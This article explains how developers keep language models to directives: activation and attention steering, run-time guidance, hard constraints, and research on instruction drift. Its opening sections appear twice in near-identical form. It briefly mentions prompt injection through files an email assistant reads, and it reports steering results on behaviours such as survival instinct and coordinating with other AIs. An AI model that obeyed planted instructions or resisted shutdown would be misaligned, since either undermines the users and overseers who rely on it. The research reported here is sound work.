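# Steering language models to keep to directives: the research from OpenAI and Anthropic, and how steering differs from prompts and hard constraints

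## What steering is, and the other ways to hold a model to a directive

In research on language models, steering means pushing a model towards a wanted behaviour while it generates text. It does not retrain the model, and it is not guaranteed to work.

OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sell access to developers who build the models into their own products. These developers usually have directives, which are standing rules the model should follow for a whole conversation or task, such as answering only in French or asking before spending money. Models often follow a directive at first and break it later, because it loses influence, competes with other rules or drops out of the text they are working from. Steering is one remedy, but the developer can also rely on the written rule alone, train the model further, or put code around the model that blocks certain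 actions.

### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words that software has turned into numbers. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next in a sequence. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The context window is the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Glossary* likens it to "working memory", as distinct from the huge body of text used in training. Developers put their directives in the system prompt, which comes before the conversation and sets the model's role and rules. The system prompt shares the context window with the rest of the text.

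A model contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next. The model computes the activations from the weights and the current text, afresh for each token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token has a running vector (a list of activations) that every layer reads and adds to. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, following *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic. Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes how much every earlier token should count, so a rule at the top of the context window affects a word written much later only to the extent that attention carries information from the rule to that word.

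A formula from Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, puts this in one line. In slightly simplified notation, the residual-stream vector r for a token, at some chosen layer, is

r = F(h, s; Θ)

where s is the token, h is the history of vectors for the tokens before it, Θ stands for the weights and F is the model's computation. Activation steering adds one term:

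r = F(h, s; Θ) + λv

Here v is a steering vector, a direction associated with some behaviour, and λ sets how hard to push along it. Researchers commonly obtain v by subtracting the model's average activations on one set of texts from those on a contrasting set. The push accumulates because earlier pushes have already shifted the vectors in the history h.

In the same formula, a prompt changes the tokens, s, and training changes the weights, Θ. Steering changes the activations computed from them as the model runs, and leaves s and Θ as they are. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares training to reshaping a landscape, prompting to choosing a starting point on it, and steering to deflecting the path across it.

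### What people mean by "steering"

Ostermann and colleagues use "steering" only for changes to a model's internal activations, as do most interpretability researchers. A closely related method, attention steering, increases the model's attention weights on chosen text, such as the developer's directive.

Agent developers use "steering" to mean something else. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps by calling tools, for example to search a mailbox or send a message. Strands Agents, a toolkit from Amazon's cloud business AWS, offers "steering handlers", software that monitors the agent and can send it a corrective message just before a tool call or just after a response. Oracle's *Steering* describes a similar feature in that company's agent software. Run-time guidance would be a clearer name, because the technique adds text to the agent's context window rather than directly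 changing the model's activations.

Some product features use "steering" in a weaker sense. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* lets a user send a message while a GPT-6 model is still working on its response. The message does not undo earlier actions or cancel tools that have already started. GitHub uses "steering" for much the same thing in its Copilot software. In both, a person notices the problem and types the correction, whereas run-time guidance uses an automatic check to detect the problem. The loosest use is in Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026), a guide to seven ways of instructing the company's coding agent, including plain instruction files.

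"Steerability", by contrast, is a property of a model. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) defines it as whether a model "can reliably follow diverse, multi-dimensional goals", and *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) has a similar definition. A model could be highly steerable in this sense without anyone changing its activations. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses the same word for how well a model responds to steering vectors. I see no reason to expect a model that is steerable in one sense to be steerable in the other, so calling a model "very steerable" is nearly useless without saying which sense is meant.

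## What steering is, and the other ways to hold a model to a directive

In research on language models, steering means pushing a model towards a desired behaviour while it generates text. It does not retrain the model, and it is not guaranteed to work.

OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sell access to their models to developers, who build them into their own products. These developers usually have directives, which are standing rules that the model should follow for a whole conversation or task, such as answering only in French or asking before spending money. Models often follow a directive at first and break it later, because it loses influence, competes with other rules or drops out of the text they are working from. Steering is one remedy. Developers can also rely on the written rule alone, train the model further, or put code around the model that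 blocks certain actions.

### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted into numbers. From a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The context window is the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Glossary* likens it to a "working memory", as distinct from the large body of text the model learned from. Developers put their directives in the system prompt, which comes before the conversation, sets the model's role and rules, and takes up part of the context window.

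Training sets a model's weights, which are numbers that stay the same from one conversation to the next. For each token, the model uses those weights and the current text to compute a new set of numbers called activations. Most current models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each token has a running vector (a list of activations) that every layer reads and adds to. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, after *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic. Attention moves information between tokens by computing, for each token, how much every earlier token should count. A rule at the top of the context window therefore affects a much later word only to the extent that attention carries information from the rule to that word.

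A formula from Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, puts this in one line. In slightly simplified notation, the residual-stream vector r for a token, at some chosen layer, is

r = F(h, s; Θ)

where s is the token, h is the history of vectors for the tokens before it, Θ stands for the weights and F is the model's computation. Activation steering adds one term:

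r = F(h, s; Θ) + λv

Here v is a steering vector, a direction associated with some behaviour, and λ sets how hard to push. Researchers commonly obtain v by subtracting the model's average activations on one set of texts from those on a contrasting set. The push accumulates because earlier pushes have already shifted the vectors in the history h.

In the formula, a prompt changes the tokens, s, and training changes the weights, Θ. Steering leaves the weights and the developer's text alone and changes what the model computes from them as it runs. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares training to reshaping a landscape, prompting to changing the starting point on it, and steering to deflecting the path across it.

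### What people mean by "steering"

Ostermann and colleagues reserve the word "steering" for changes to a model's internal activations. Attention steering is a closely related method that raises the weight that attention gives to chosen text, such as the developer's written directive.

Agent developers use "steering" to mean something else. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps by calling tools, for example to search a mailbox or send a message. Strands Agents, a toolkit from Amazon's cloud business AWS, offers "steering handlers", software that monitors the agent and can send it a corrective message just before a tool call or just after a response. Oracle's *Steering* describes a similar feature in the company's agent software. A clearer name for the technique is run-time guidance. It adds timely text to the context window and does not intervene inside the model.

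Some products use the word "steering" more loosely. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* lets a user send a message while a GPT-6 model is still working on its response, but it does not undo earlier actions or cancel tools that have already started. GitHub uses the word for much the same thing in Copilot. In both cases a person has to notice the problem and type the correction, whereas in run-time guidance an automatic check detects the problem. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) uses the word most loosely, as a guide to seven ways of instructing the company's coding agent, including plain instruction files.

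"Steerability", by contrast, is a property of a model. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) defines it as whether a model "can reliably follow diverse, multi-dimensional goals", and *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) defines it similarly. A model could be highly steerable in this sense without anyone modifying its activations. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses the same word for how well a model responds to steering vectors. A model need not have both properties, so the claim that it is "very steerable" is nearly useless unless the reader knows which one is meant.

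### An email assistant with two directives

Suppose an assistant sorts, answers and deletes mail for an office worker, and its developer has given it two directives: delete nothing without approval, and stay courteous.

Code can check the deletion rule exactly. The program around the model keeps a list of the messages the user has approved for deletion. When the model requests a deletion, the program checks whether that message is on the list.

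There is no such test for courtesy. Strands Agents gives a sample handler that stops an email containing "URGENT" or "!!!" and instructs the agent to rewrite it in a calmer tone. The handler would allow the curt sentence "As I have now explained twice, the form is attached" but stop a friendly reply that quoted a subject line containing "URGENT". For rules of this kind, Strands Agents' *Lesson 7* uses a second model as judge, with a rule against overpromising timelines as its example.

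Breaking the rule on deletion can also do more harm than breaking the rule on courtesy, because a deleted contract may be gone for good, while a curt email only calls for an apology. A method that nearly always works might therefore be acceptable for courtesy but not for deletion.

### Five approaches to the same two rules

| Approach | What it changes | Who can use it | What it costs | What it guarantees |
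|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only instruction | The text at the start | Anyone who writes the system prompt | Tokens in every call | Nothing |
| Training | The weights | The model's maker, customers with fine-tuning access, anyone with an open-weight model and the hardware | Data and computing power; hard to reverse | Better odds, no certainty |
| Activation or attention steering | The computation inside the running model | Whoever runs the model | Finding the right vector or text, and the right strength; side effects | Nothing by itself |
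| Run-time guidance | The text, at the moment of action | Whoever builds the agent | A check at each step, often a second model call | That the check runs, not that its verdict is right |
| Hard constraint | What the surrounding program will carry out | Whoever builds or administers the agent | Programming; blocks legitimate actions if too crude | The coded condition, on every route the code covers |

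A prompt-only instruction is a directive given only in the model's input. For the email assistant, that means two sentences, which the developer can write or change in a minute. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code, its coding agent, that Claude treats their instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration", and advises them to keep each file under 200 lines because longer ones reduce adherence. Anthropic calls an instruction "the wrong tool" for something that must never happen. Claude will follow it most of the time, but can fail to in a long session or when a file it opens contains a planted command (a prompt injection). An email assistant is especially exposed to prompt injection because strangers write much of what it reads.

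Training builds the behaviour into the weights. The developer might write a grader, a program that scores responses, and give high marks for politeness and for asking before deleting. In the method described in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the training algorithm then shifts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This does not guarantee the behaviour, so an assistant that asks first in 999 cases out of 1,000 still deletes something without asking in the other. Ostermann and colleagues recommend changing the weights when a change should be global and lasting, which suits courtesy better than a rule that only some customers want. OpenAI is also phasing out fine-tuning for customers, which lets them train a model further for their own purposes. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start since 7 May 2026,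 and active customers cannot create new training jobs from 6 January 2027.

With activation steering, the developer would add a courtesy vector to the residual stream while the assistant writes. Courtesy is a matter of degree and runs through every sentence, so a steady push makes sense, and setting λ to zero removes it at once. Activation steering suits the deletion rule poorly, because whether a deletion is allowed depends on what the user has approved, and a constant push against deleting would also hold back deletions the user wants. Attention steering looks more promising for that rule, because it strengthens the influence of the written rule and leaves the model to apply it. Either method, applied too strongly, can make the text repetitive or incoherent, which researchers call oversteering. Directions inside a model also overlap, so a push on one trait may change others. Ostermann and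 colleagues write that activation steering "does not by itself provide guarantees about robustness, safety, or long-term stability", and want it used within a larger system of monitoring and enforcement.

Run-time guidance takes effect when the assistant is about to act. Suppose it has drafted a rude reply and calls the tool that sends mail. In Strands Agents, the handler can let the call proceed, cancel it and send feedback so that the agent tries again, or pause for a human's approval. When a model does the judging, the toolkit creates a new one for every check, so each tool call adds a model call. Tools that share the name can work differently. Oracle's "guide" option lets the tool call go through and adds a note for the agent to read. The note can improve the tone of the next email, but it comes too late to save a message the agent has just deleted. Oracle has a separate option that blocks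 the call.

A hard constraint works because the assistant cannot delete anything by itself. It can only produce a request, which the surrounding program carries out or refuses. Developers attach their checks at hooks, which are points in the program where outside code runs automatically, such as before any tool call. As AWS puts it, "The model cannot opt out." The guarantee covers only the actions that are checked, so if the assistant can also create a filter that deletes incoming mail, the programmer must check that too. Approval must come from something the model cannot write to, such as a button in the mail program. These checks can stop a reply from being sent, but they cannot make it courteous.

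The same hook can carry either guidance or a hard constraint, depending on how the program reaches its decision. In Claude Code, Anthropic offers hooks that run fixed commands and hooks that ask a Claude model when the decision needs judgement. Strands Agents has a sample policy for a judging model that requires a human to confirm emails to external domains. That rule is only as dependable as the judging model, although a few lines of code could check the recipient's address against a list instead.

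### Who can reach a model's internals

Mishra and colleagues point out that most people who use a language model control it only through text and cannot see its internals. This is called black-box access. White-box access means being able to read or change the model's activations, and OpenAI and Anthropic have it for their own models. A customer who sends text to a closed model over the internet cannot add a vector to its residual stream. To do that, a developer needs an open-weight model, one whose weights its maker has published, and control over the computers that run it.

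Even then, vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models to many users, does not support reading or modifying activations and attention, according to Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) in *vLLM Hook v1*. Their plug-in, an IBM project, adds this. The host sets the layers, the steering vector and its strength in a configuration file, and can override these settings for a single request. One user's email assistant could therefore run with a courtesy vector and the next user's without one. Ko and colleagues describe the overhead during text generation as small, but warn that intercepting too many internal states slows the service down.

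In one strict sense, a customer without such access cannot get the same effect from a prompt, because Mishra and colleagues prove that, almost surely, no prompt puts a model into the internal state that steering produces. Vocabulary and context window are both finite, so prompts correspond to isolated points in a continuous space of activations, and a steered vector has probability zero of landing exactly on one of them. Even a vector built to match at one token loses the match at the next. The proof assumes smooth functions inside the model and random weights at the start of training. For safety testing, Mishra and colleagues conclude that breaking a model's safeguards by steering does not show that users could break them with prompts.

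The theorem has limited importance for the email assistant because it is about whether internal states are exactly equal, and even two prompts that differ by one word put the model into different states. A customer with only a system prompt may still get replies as courteous as those a steering vector would produce.

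## 2017 to 2023: from one sentiment neuron to steering vectors

In 2017, a year before its first GPT model, OpenAI published an early demonstration that changing a language model's activations changes what it writes. The researchers held one activation at a fixed value. Today's method, which adds a steering vector to the residual stream, developed over the next six years, mostly outside OpenAI and Anthropic.

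### One unit that tracked sentiment

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. They trained it only to predict the next byte, which in English text is usually the next character. The model was a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer. It read text one byte at a time and carried information forward in 4,096 numbers, called units.

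To find out what those units had captured, the researchers ran labelled reviews through the model and fitted a simple classifier to predict whether each review was positive or negative from the units' values at the end of the review. One unit stood out among those the classifier relied on. On film reviews from the website IMDB, its values formed two separate clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A cut-off on this unit's value classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together, so this one unit held almost all the model's information about sentiment. The best system of the time, which had learned from labelled reviews, scored 94.09%.

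The training data had no labels showing which reviews were positive. Radford and colleagues called it an open question why the concept of sentiment emerged so cleanly, and suggested that sentiment helps predict what comes next in a review.

They then fixed the unit's value at every step. At +1 the model generated positive reviews ("Best hammock ever!"), and at −1 it generated negative ones ("A waste of time and money"). Some of the negative reviews still contained praise, and one began "Great little item". The researchers suspected this was because the training data had over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. They printed random samples but gave no success rate, so the evidence for control is much weaker than the evidence for classification.

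Fixing a unit's value also discards whatever the model had computed for it, and the method works only for concepts that a single unit represents. Later researchers looked for directions that span many units, and Anthropic and OpenAI eventually used sparse autoencoders to find large numbers of them.

### Steering with gradients, and why it was slow

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, steered a transformer, OpenAI's GPT-2, in a version with 345 million parameters. Most of the team worked at Uber AI. They wanted to control topic and sentiment without retraining, so they paired GPT-2 with a tiny second model that scored how well a text matched the wanted attribute. For a topic, this could be a mere list of words. For sentiment, it was a classifier with a single layer. The reasoning follows Bayes' rule:

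p(x | a) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x)

A text x is likely, given the attribute a, if GPT-2 finds it plausible and the classifier finds that it has the attribute.

The classifier's gradient shows which way to change each activation to raise the score. For every token, the program ran GPT-2 forward, computed the score, worked backwards through the network to get the gradient, and nudged the stored activations that attention reads from earlier tokens. It did this three to ten times, ran GPT-2 forward once more, and then picked the token. Ordinary generation needs one forward pass per token, so a 300-token email would take 900 to 3,000 extra rounds of forward and backward computation.

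Steering by the gradient alone soon produces nonsense that the classifier scores highly. Dathathri and colleagues countered this by penalising departures from GPT-2's normal predictions and by mixing the steered probabilities with the original ones.

Human judges found 11.1% of the unsteered passages and 46.9% of the steered ones to be on topic, while fluency fell from 3.60 to 3.39 out of 5. Sentiment was harder to steer. Steering raised the share of passages with the right sentiment from 19.3% to 39.6%, but fluency fell from 3.54 to 2.79. Generating several unsteered passages and using the classifier to pick the best reached 41.5% with no loss of fluency. Combining the two techniques reached 73.7%.

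Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, still used gradients, but to find a vector they could store and reuse. They tested whether adding one vector to the activations of an unmodified GPT-2, this time with 117 million parameters, could make it produce a chosen sentence. For each sentence, they started with a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent to make the sentence as probable as they could. Given only that vector and a start token, the model reproduced the sentence almost perfectly, scoring over 99 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap.

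Recovery depended heavily on where the vector was added. It was complete at layers 6 and 7 of 12, but BLEU was only 34 at the embedding, where tokens enter the model, and 7 just before the output. Subramani and colleagues also found that random strings of tokens were harder to recover than real sentences, so the vectors were drawing on what the model had learned about language as well as storing text.

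A second experiment came closer to modern steering. The team found vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other. Adding the difference at a strength of 1.5 turned "the desserts were very bland" into "the desserts were very tasty". When the team steered in the opposite direction, "The taste is excellent!" stayed the same at a strength of 1, became "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter" at 1.5, and became "the taste is unpleasant" at 2. The repetition looks like oversteering, though in this case a higher strength gave a clean sentence again.

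### The steering formula, with a worked calculation

In 2023 researchers found that they could skip the search for each sentence and compute a useful direction from the model's own activations. In its simplest form the recipe has five steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts that are as alike as possible, except that one of each pair shows the behaviour and the other does not.
2. Run the model on all of them and record the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token.
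3. Subtract the average without the behaviour from the average with it. The difference is the steering vector, v.
4. Do the same at other layers, and keep the layer where adding v changes behaviour most on fresh test questions.
5. While the model generates text, add a multiple of v at that layer.

The last step is the steering formula:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the model's own vector, h' is the steered vector and α is the strength, which Mishra and colleagues write as λ. A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour.

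Consider a toy model whose residual stream holds two numbers. (A large version of GPT-2 has 1,600.) Suppose the average activations are (3, 1) on courteous texts and (1, 1) on curt ones. Then

v = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0)

Now the model is writing an email, its current vector is h = (1, 1), and the developer sets α to 0.5:

h' = (1, 1) + 0.5 × (2, 0) = (2, 1)

Suppose the next word can be either "gladly" or "whatever", and their scores are the first and second coordinates. The model converts scores to probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Before steering, the probability of "gladly" is e¹ / (e¹ + e¹) = 0.50. After steering, it is e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / 10.11 = 0.73.

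Raising α to 5 gives h' = (11, 1) and a probability above 0.9999. The model would then write "gladly" almost regardless of whether it fit the sentence, which is a simple example of oversteering. Real models are less predictable because the remaining layers process the shifted vector before the model scores any words.

The formula also makes the same addition regardless of how much of the behaviour is already present. If h were already (3, 1), the probability of "gladly" would be 0.88, and the same addition would raise it to 0.95. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises the method for this, because it means that a given α does not correspond to a given amount of behaviour.

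### Four versions of the recipe

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used a method called activation addition, which needed only one pair of prompts. They ran GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) on "Love" and "Hate" and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at a chosen layer. They then multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the activations at the start of the user's prompt, which affected later tokens through attention. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

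Turner and colleagues tested whether this method only adds an extra word to the prompt, using a vector for "Anger" minus "Calm" at layer 20. Inserting just the raw embeddings of the two words at that layer made the text hardly any angrier. Inserting the activations that the model had built up over the preceding layers did make it angrier, so most of the effect came from the model's processing of the words.

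A single pair carries a lot of noise, however. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over 290 to 1,000 pairs for each behaviour. The paper first came out under the name Rimsky, and works such as *Angular Steering* (2025) cite it that way. Each pair consisted of the same multiple-choice question followed by "A" in one copy and "B" in the other, where one letter stood for the behaviour and the other for its opposite. The researchers recorded the activations a at the answer letter and averaged the differences over all N questions q:

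v = (1/N) Σ [a(q, matching answer) − a(q, opposite answer)]

They then added v at every token after the user's prompt. Of the layers they tried, layer 13 worked best in Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, and usually layer 14 or 15 in the 13B version. (7B and 13B stand for billions of parameters.)

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, aimed at truthfulness and intervened at a finer grain. Each layer's attention is split among many heads, which work in parallel. The Harvard team trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the output of every head in LLaMA-7B, an earlier Meta model, to tell true answers from false ones. Many heads did no better than chance, but the best probe was right 83.3% of the time. The team steered only the 48 best heads and left the others alone. In simplified notation, the output z of each chosen head became

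z' = z + ασθ

where θ is the truthful direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α was 15. For θ, the difference between the average true and average false activations worked better than the direction the probe itself had learned.

Li and colleagues pointed out that, because this method adds the same vector every time, the vector can be written permanently into the model's weights. They published a Llama 2 model altered in this way. The intervention then needs no extra computation at run time, but users can no longer switch it off.

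In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) gave the field a broader framework that separated reading a concept from controlling it. The group was led from the Center for AI Safety and Carnegie Mellon University. To read a concept, they showed the model short texts with a question, such as how much honesty each contained, collected the activations at the last token, and took differences between pairs. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which those differences varied most, which they called a "reading vector". Projecting new activations onto this vector gives a measure of the concept. Between 5 and 128 unlabeled texts were typically enough to find the vector.

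A direction that predicts honesty may only be correlated with it, so Zou and colleagues also intervened. Besides adding the vector, they could remove the part of h that lies along it:

h' = h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v

In the toy model this turns (1, 1) into (0, 1) and lowers the probability of "gladly" to 0.27. The team also built a new vector for each input by running the input under two opposing prompts. These "contrast vectors" steered considerably better than a fixed reading vector but needed extra computation for every response. To avoid that computation, the team trained small add-on weights to imitate the shift.

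### How well steering worked in 2023

Steering changed the topic of a model's output much more than its toxicity. With Turner and colleagues' wedding vector added at the best layer, over 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions mentioned weddings, up from about 2%. On prompts that tend to draw out abuse, the love–hate vector lowered the average toxicity score of OPT, another Meta model, from 0.134 to 0.112. A revision of the paper added Llama 3, a newer model that was less toxic to begin with, and its score fell from 0.114 to 0.108.

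The usual test for truthfulness was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Li and colleagues scored answers on both truth and informativeness, so that a model could not score well by declining to answer. Their method raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. On three other question sets, the same directions raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy by 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points.

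Zou and colleagues found that Llama 2 Chat models chose the right TruthfulQA answer 32.3% of the time on average. By applying a reading vector to the same models' activations, the researchers could identify the right answer about 60% of the time. So the models often represented the right answer but gave a wrong one. Steering towards honesty improved accuracy by 18.1 percentage points.

Steering beat written instructions on some tests but not others. When Li and colleagues gave each method the same small share of the questions, steering raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5% to 43.5%, but putting sample answers in the prompt raised it to 49.5%. Using both raised it to 51.4%.

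Panickssery and colleagues compared their vectors with system prompts, which is the comparison most directly relevant to directives. The scores below are the average probability, over 50 questions, that Llama 2 13B Chat assigned to the answer matching each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Neither | Vector only | System prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
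| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination (making things up) | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring short-term reward | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing to please) | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The vector did better than the prompt on four behaviours and worse on three. Using both was best on five, which is the strongest result in the paper. The vector had no useful effect on sycophancy, and it slightly weakened a refusal prompt that was already working. The survival-instinct scores seem to be reversed, since the prompt meant to raise them described the model as "happy to be turned off or destroyed". The prompts were only a sentence long, and the researchers conceded that better ones might have closed the gap.

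Making a vector was also faster, taking less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning on the same kind of data took about ten minutes on two. Fine-tuning the 7B model towards sycophancy did not carry over to its written answers, which GPT-4 rated 0.00 out of 10 for sycophancy. Steering raised the rating, but only from 0.58 to 1.26.

### Side effects and failures

All these methods reduced the quality of the text. Turner and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is higher when another model assigns the text a lower probability. When they steered OPT to continue negative film reviews in a positive tone, the success rate rose from 44.5% to 56.4%, but perplexity rose from 9.4 to 21.0. As Li and colleagues raised α, LLaMA-7B answered more questions with "I have no comment", which is truthful but useless.

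Panickssery and colleagues limited their multipliers because larger ones made the model's writing worse. They also tested general knowledge with MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and reported no significant harm. That conclusion is generous, because subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the model's score from 0.63 to 0.57. They had reduced each question to two options, so guessing scores 0.50, and the drop removed nearly half of the model's lead over chance. Most other changes were smaller, and several were slight gains.

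Turner and colleagues also reported failures. "Love" had no effect unless they subtracted "Hate", and the wedding vector at a coefficient of 100 produced broken sentences about weddings. The failure most relevant to enforcing directives involved a conditional rule. They tried to make a vector from the statement that whenever the speaker says "goose", a special shriek follows. On a prompt about the geese in New York's parks, the steered model produced gibberish and no shriek. Vectors made this way could convey a mood or a topic, but this one did not convey the conditional rule. Researchers later had more success with vectors for explicit instructions, and others came to doubt that a single direction can capture every behaviour.

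### Who developed the method

OpenAI discovered the sentiment neuron and released GPT-2, which Dathathri et al., Subramani et al. and Turner et al. used in their experiments. Researchers at Uber AI and the Allen Institute for AI moved the work from gradients to reusable vectors, and two of the 2022 paper's three authors worked at the Allen Institute. In 2023, independent researchers and teams at Harvard and the Center for AI Safety took the lead.

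Anthropic contributed more to this research towards the end of the period. The activation addition paper had seven authors, one of whom worked at Anthropic. The contrastive activation addition paper had six, three of whom worked there, including Panickssery. Most of its multiple-choice questions also came from Anthropic, but its experiments used Llama 2, not Claude.

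## 2021 to 2026: how models lose directives, and training against it

While some researchers learned to steer models from the inside, others measured how well models follow written directives without such steering, and trained them to follow those directives better. When a model breaks a rule it was given an hour ago, people tend to say it "forgot", a word that covers three different failures. The directive may still be in the context window but have less influence than it did at first. It may be competing with too many other instructions. Or it may be gone, because the software around the model cut off the oldest text (truncation) or replaced it with a summary (compaction).

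A developer can recognise the third failure by reading the text the model actually receives. Identifying the failure matters because a remedy for one can be useless against another.

| What went wrong | What can help | What will not help |
|---|---|---|
| The directive is present but has lost influence | Repeating it near the end of the text; attention or activation steering; training on long conversations | A larger context window |
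| Too many instructions compete | Fewer rules; moving some into code; an order of priority where they conflict; a newer model | Repeating all of them |
| Compaction or truncation removed the directive | Storing it elsewhere and putting it back; training it into the weights; a steering vector | Attention steering, which has no text to act on |

Hard constraints help in all three cases, but only with rules that code can check.

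### Drift in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5

In 2024 several of the Harvard researchers behind inference-time intervention published a benchmark for instruction drift. They had two chatbots talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. One played the user and the other was the agent under test. At each round the researchers asked the agent a question to test whether it still followed its system prompt. For example, if the prompt told it to speak French, they could check the language of its answer.

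Llama 2 Chat 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds. GPT-3.5 did better, but its stability fell by 10% in a test with 200 random pairs of system prompts.

The team suspected attention. For each new token, attention divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens in the context. The researchers added up the part that went to the system prompt:

π(t) = Σ α(t, i), over all tokens i in the system prompt

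Here α(t, i) is the weight that token t gives to token i. π stayed roughly level while the agent was writing a reply, but fell from one turn to the next as messages from the other chatbot came in.

Their explanation is geometric. A system prompt is short, so its vectors span few dimensions, and the team assumed that they lie close to a narrow cone. In a simplified transformer, attention builds each new vector by adding up earlier ones, so the agent's own words stay close to the same cone. A user's message brings in vectors from outside, and the cone that holds the whole conversation widens. If the system prompt spans d₁ dimensions and the conversation spans d₂, the first cone's share of the second shrinks at least as fast, up to a constant, as

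ε^(d₂ − d₁)

where ε, a number below 1, is how far vectors may stray from their cone. With ε at 0.1, three extra dimensions shrink this bound a thousandfold. The theory fits the pattern in π, but it leaves out much of a real transformer. It also describes the space that the vectors could occupy, and the researchers conceded that they had not tracked where in that space the vectors lie.

A better test of the attention hypothesis is to raise π and see whether the agent drifts less. The team did this with a method called split-softmax, which changes the weights in every attention operation:

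α′ = α × π^k / π, for tokens in the system prompt

α′ = α × (1 − π^k) / (1 − π), for all other tokens

The developer chooses k between 0 and 1. At 1 nothing changes, and lower values push harder.

Suppose the system prompt has two tokens with weights 0.01 and 0.03, so π is 0.04. If k is 0.5, π^k is 0.2. The two weights grow fivefold, to 0.05 and 0.15, and every other weight is multiplied by 0.8 / 0.96 = 0.83, so the total remains 1. If π were 0.25, the same k would only double it. Split-softmax therefore increases the system prompt's weights by a larger factor when attention to the prompt has decayed further.

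The researchers compared it with two other remedies on Llama 2 Chat 70B, in 16-turn conversations. One repeated the system prompt before some of the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, ran the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerated the difference between the two predictions:

log p̂ = log p(without) + α [log p(with) − log p(without)]

In this formula, α sets the strength, and values above 1 exaggerate the effect. All three methods can damage the model's other abilities, so the team compared them at equal losses of accuracy on MMLU, the exam questions that Panickssery and colleagues also used. Classifier-free guidance worked very well in the first round but then became less effective. Split-softmax was at least as good as repetition overall, and it used none of the context window. It did better than repetition early in the conversation, but repetition worked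 better in the later turns, where a remedy for drift matters most.

### Long conversations with newer models

Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are several generations old. Newer models still do worse in long conversations, though not always because they lose a directive.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 tasks, such as writing a function or solving a word problem, into pieces that a simulated user revealed one at a time. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, average performance was 39% lower than when the models received the whole task at once. Putting all the pieces into a single message lowered performance by only about 5%, so rewording the tasks doesn't explain most of the drop.

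Each model attempted each task ten times. A model's score on its good runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled. The models tended to guess at missing details, commit to an early answer and fail to correct it. Restating all the earlier details at every turn raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 65.3 out of 100, still far below the 93.0 it scored when given the whole task at once.

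This is weak evidence that models lose directives, because the models were not given the full instructions at the start. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the gap comes from misunderstanding between user and model, not from a lack of ability. The gap persisted in later models, however. In *TurnWise* (2026), GPT-5 Chat did worse in multi-turn conversations than its single-turn performance would predict.

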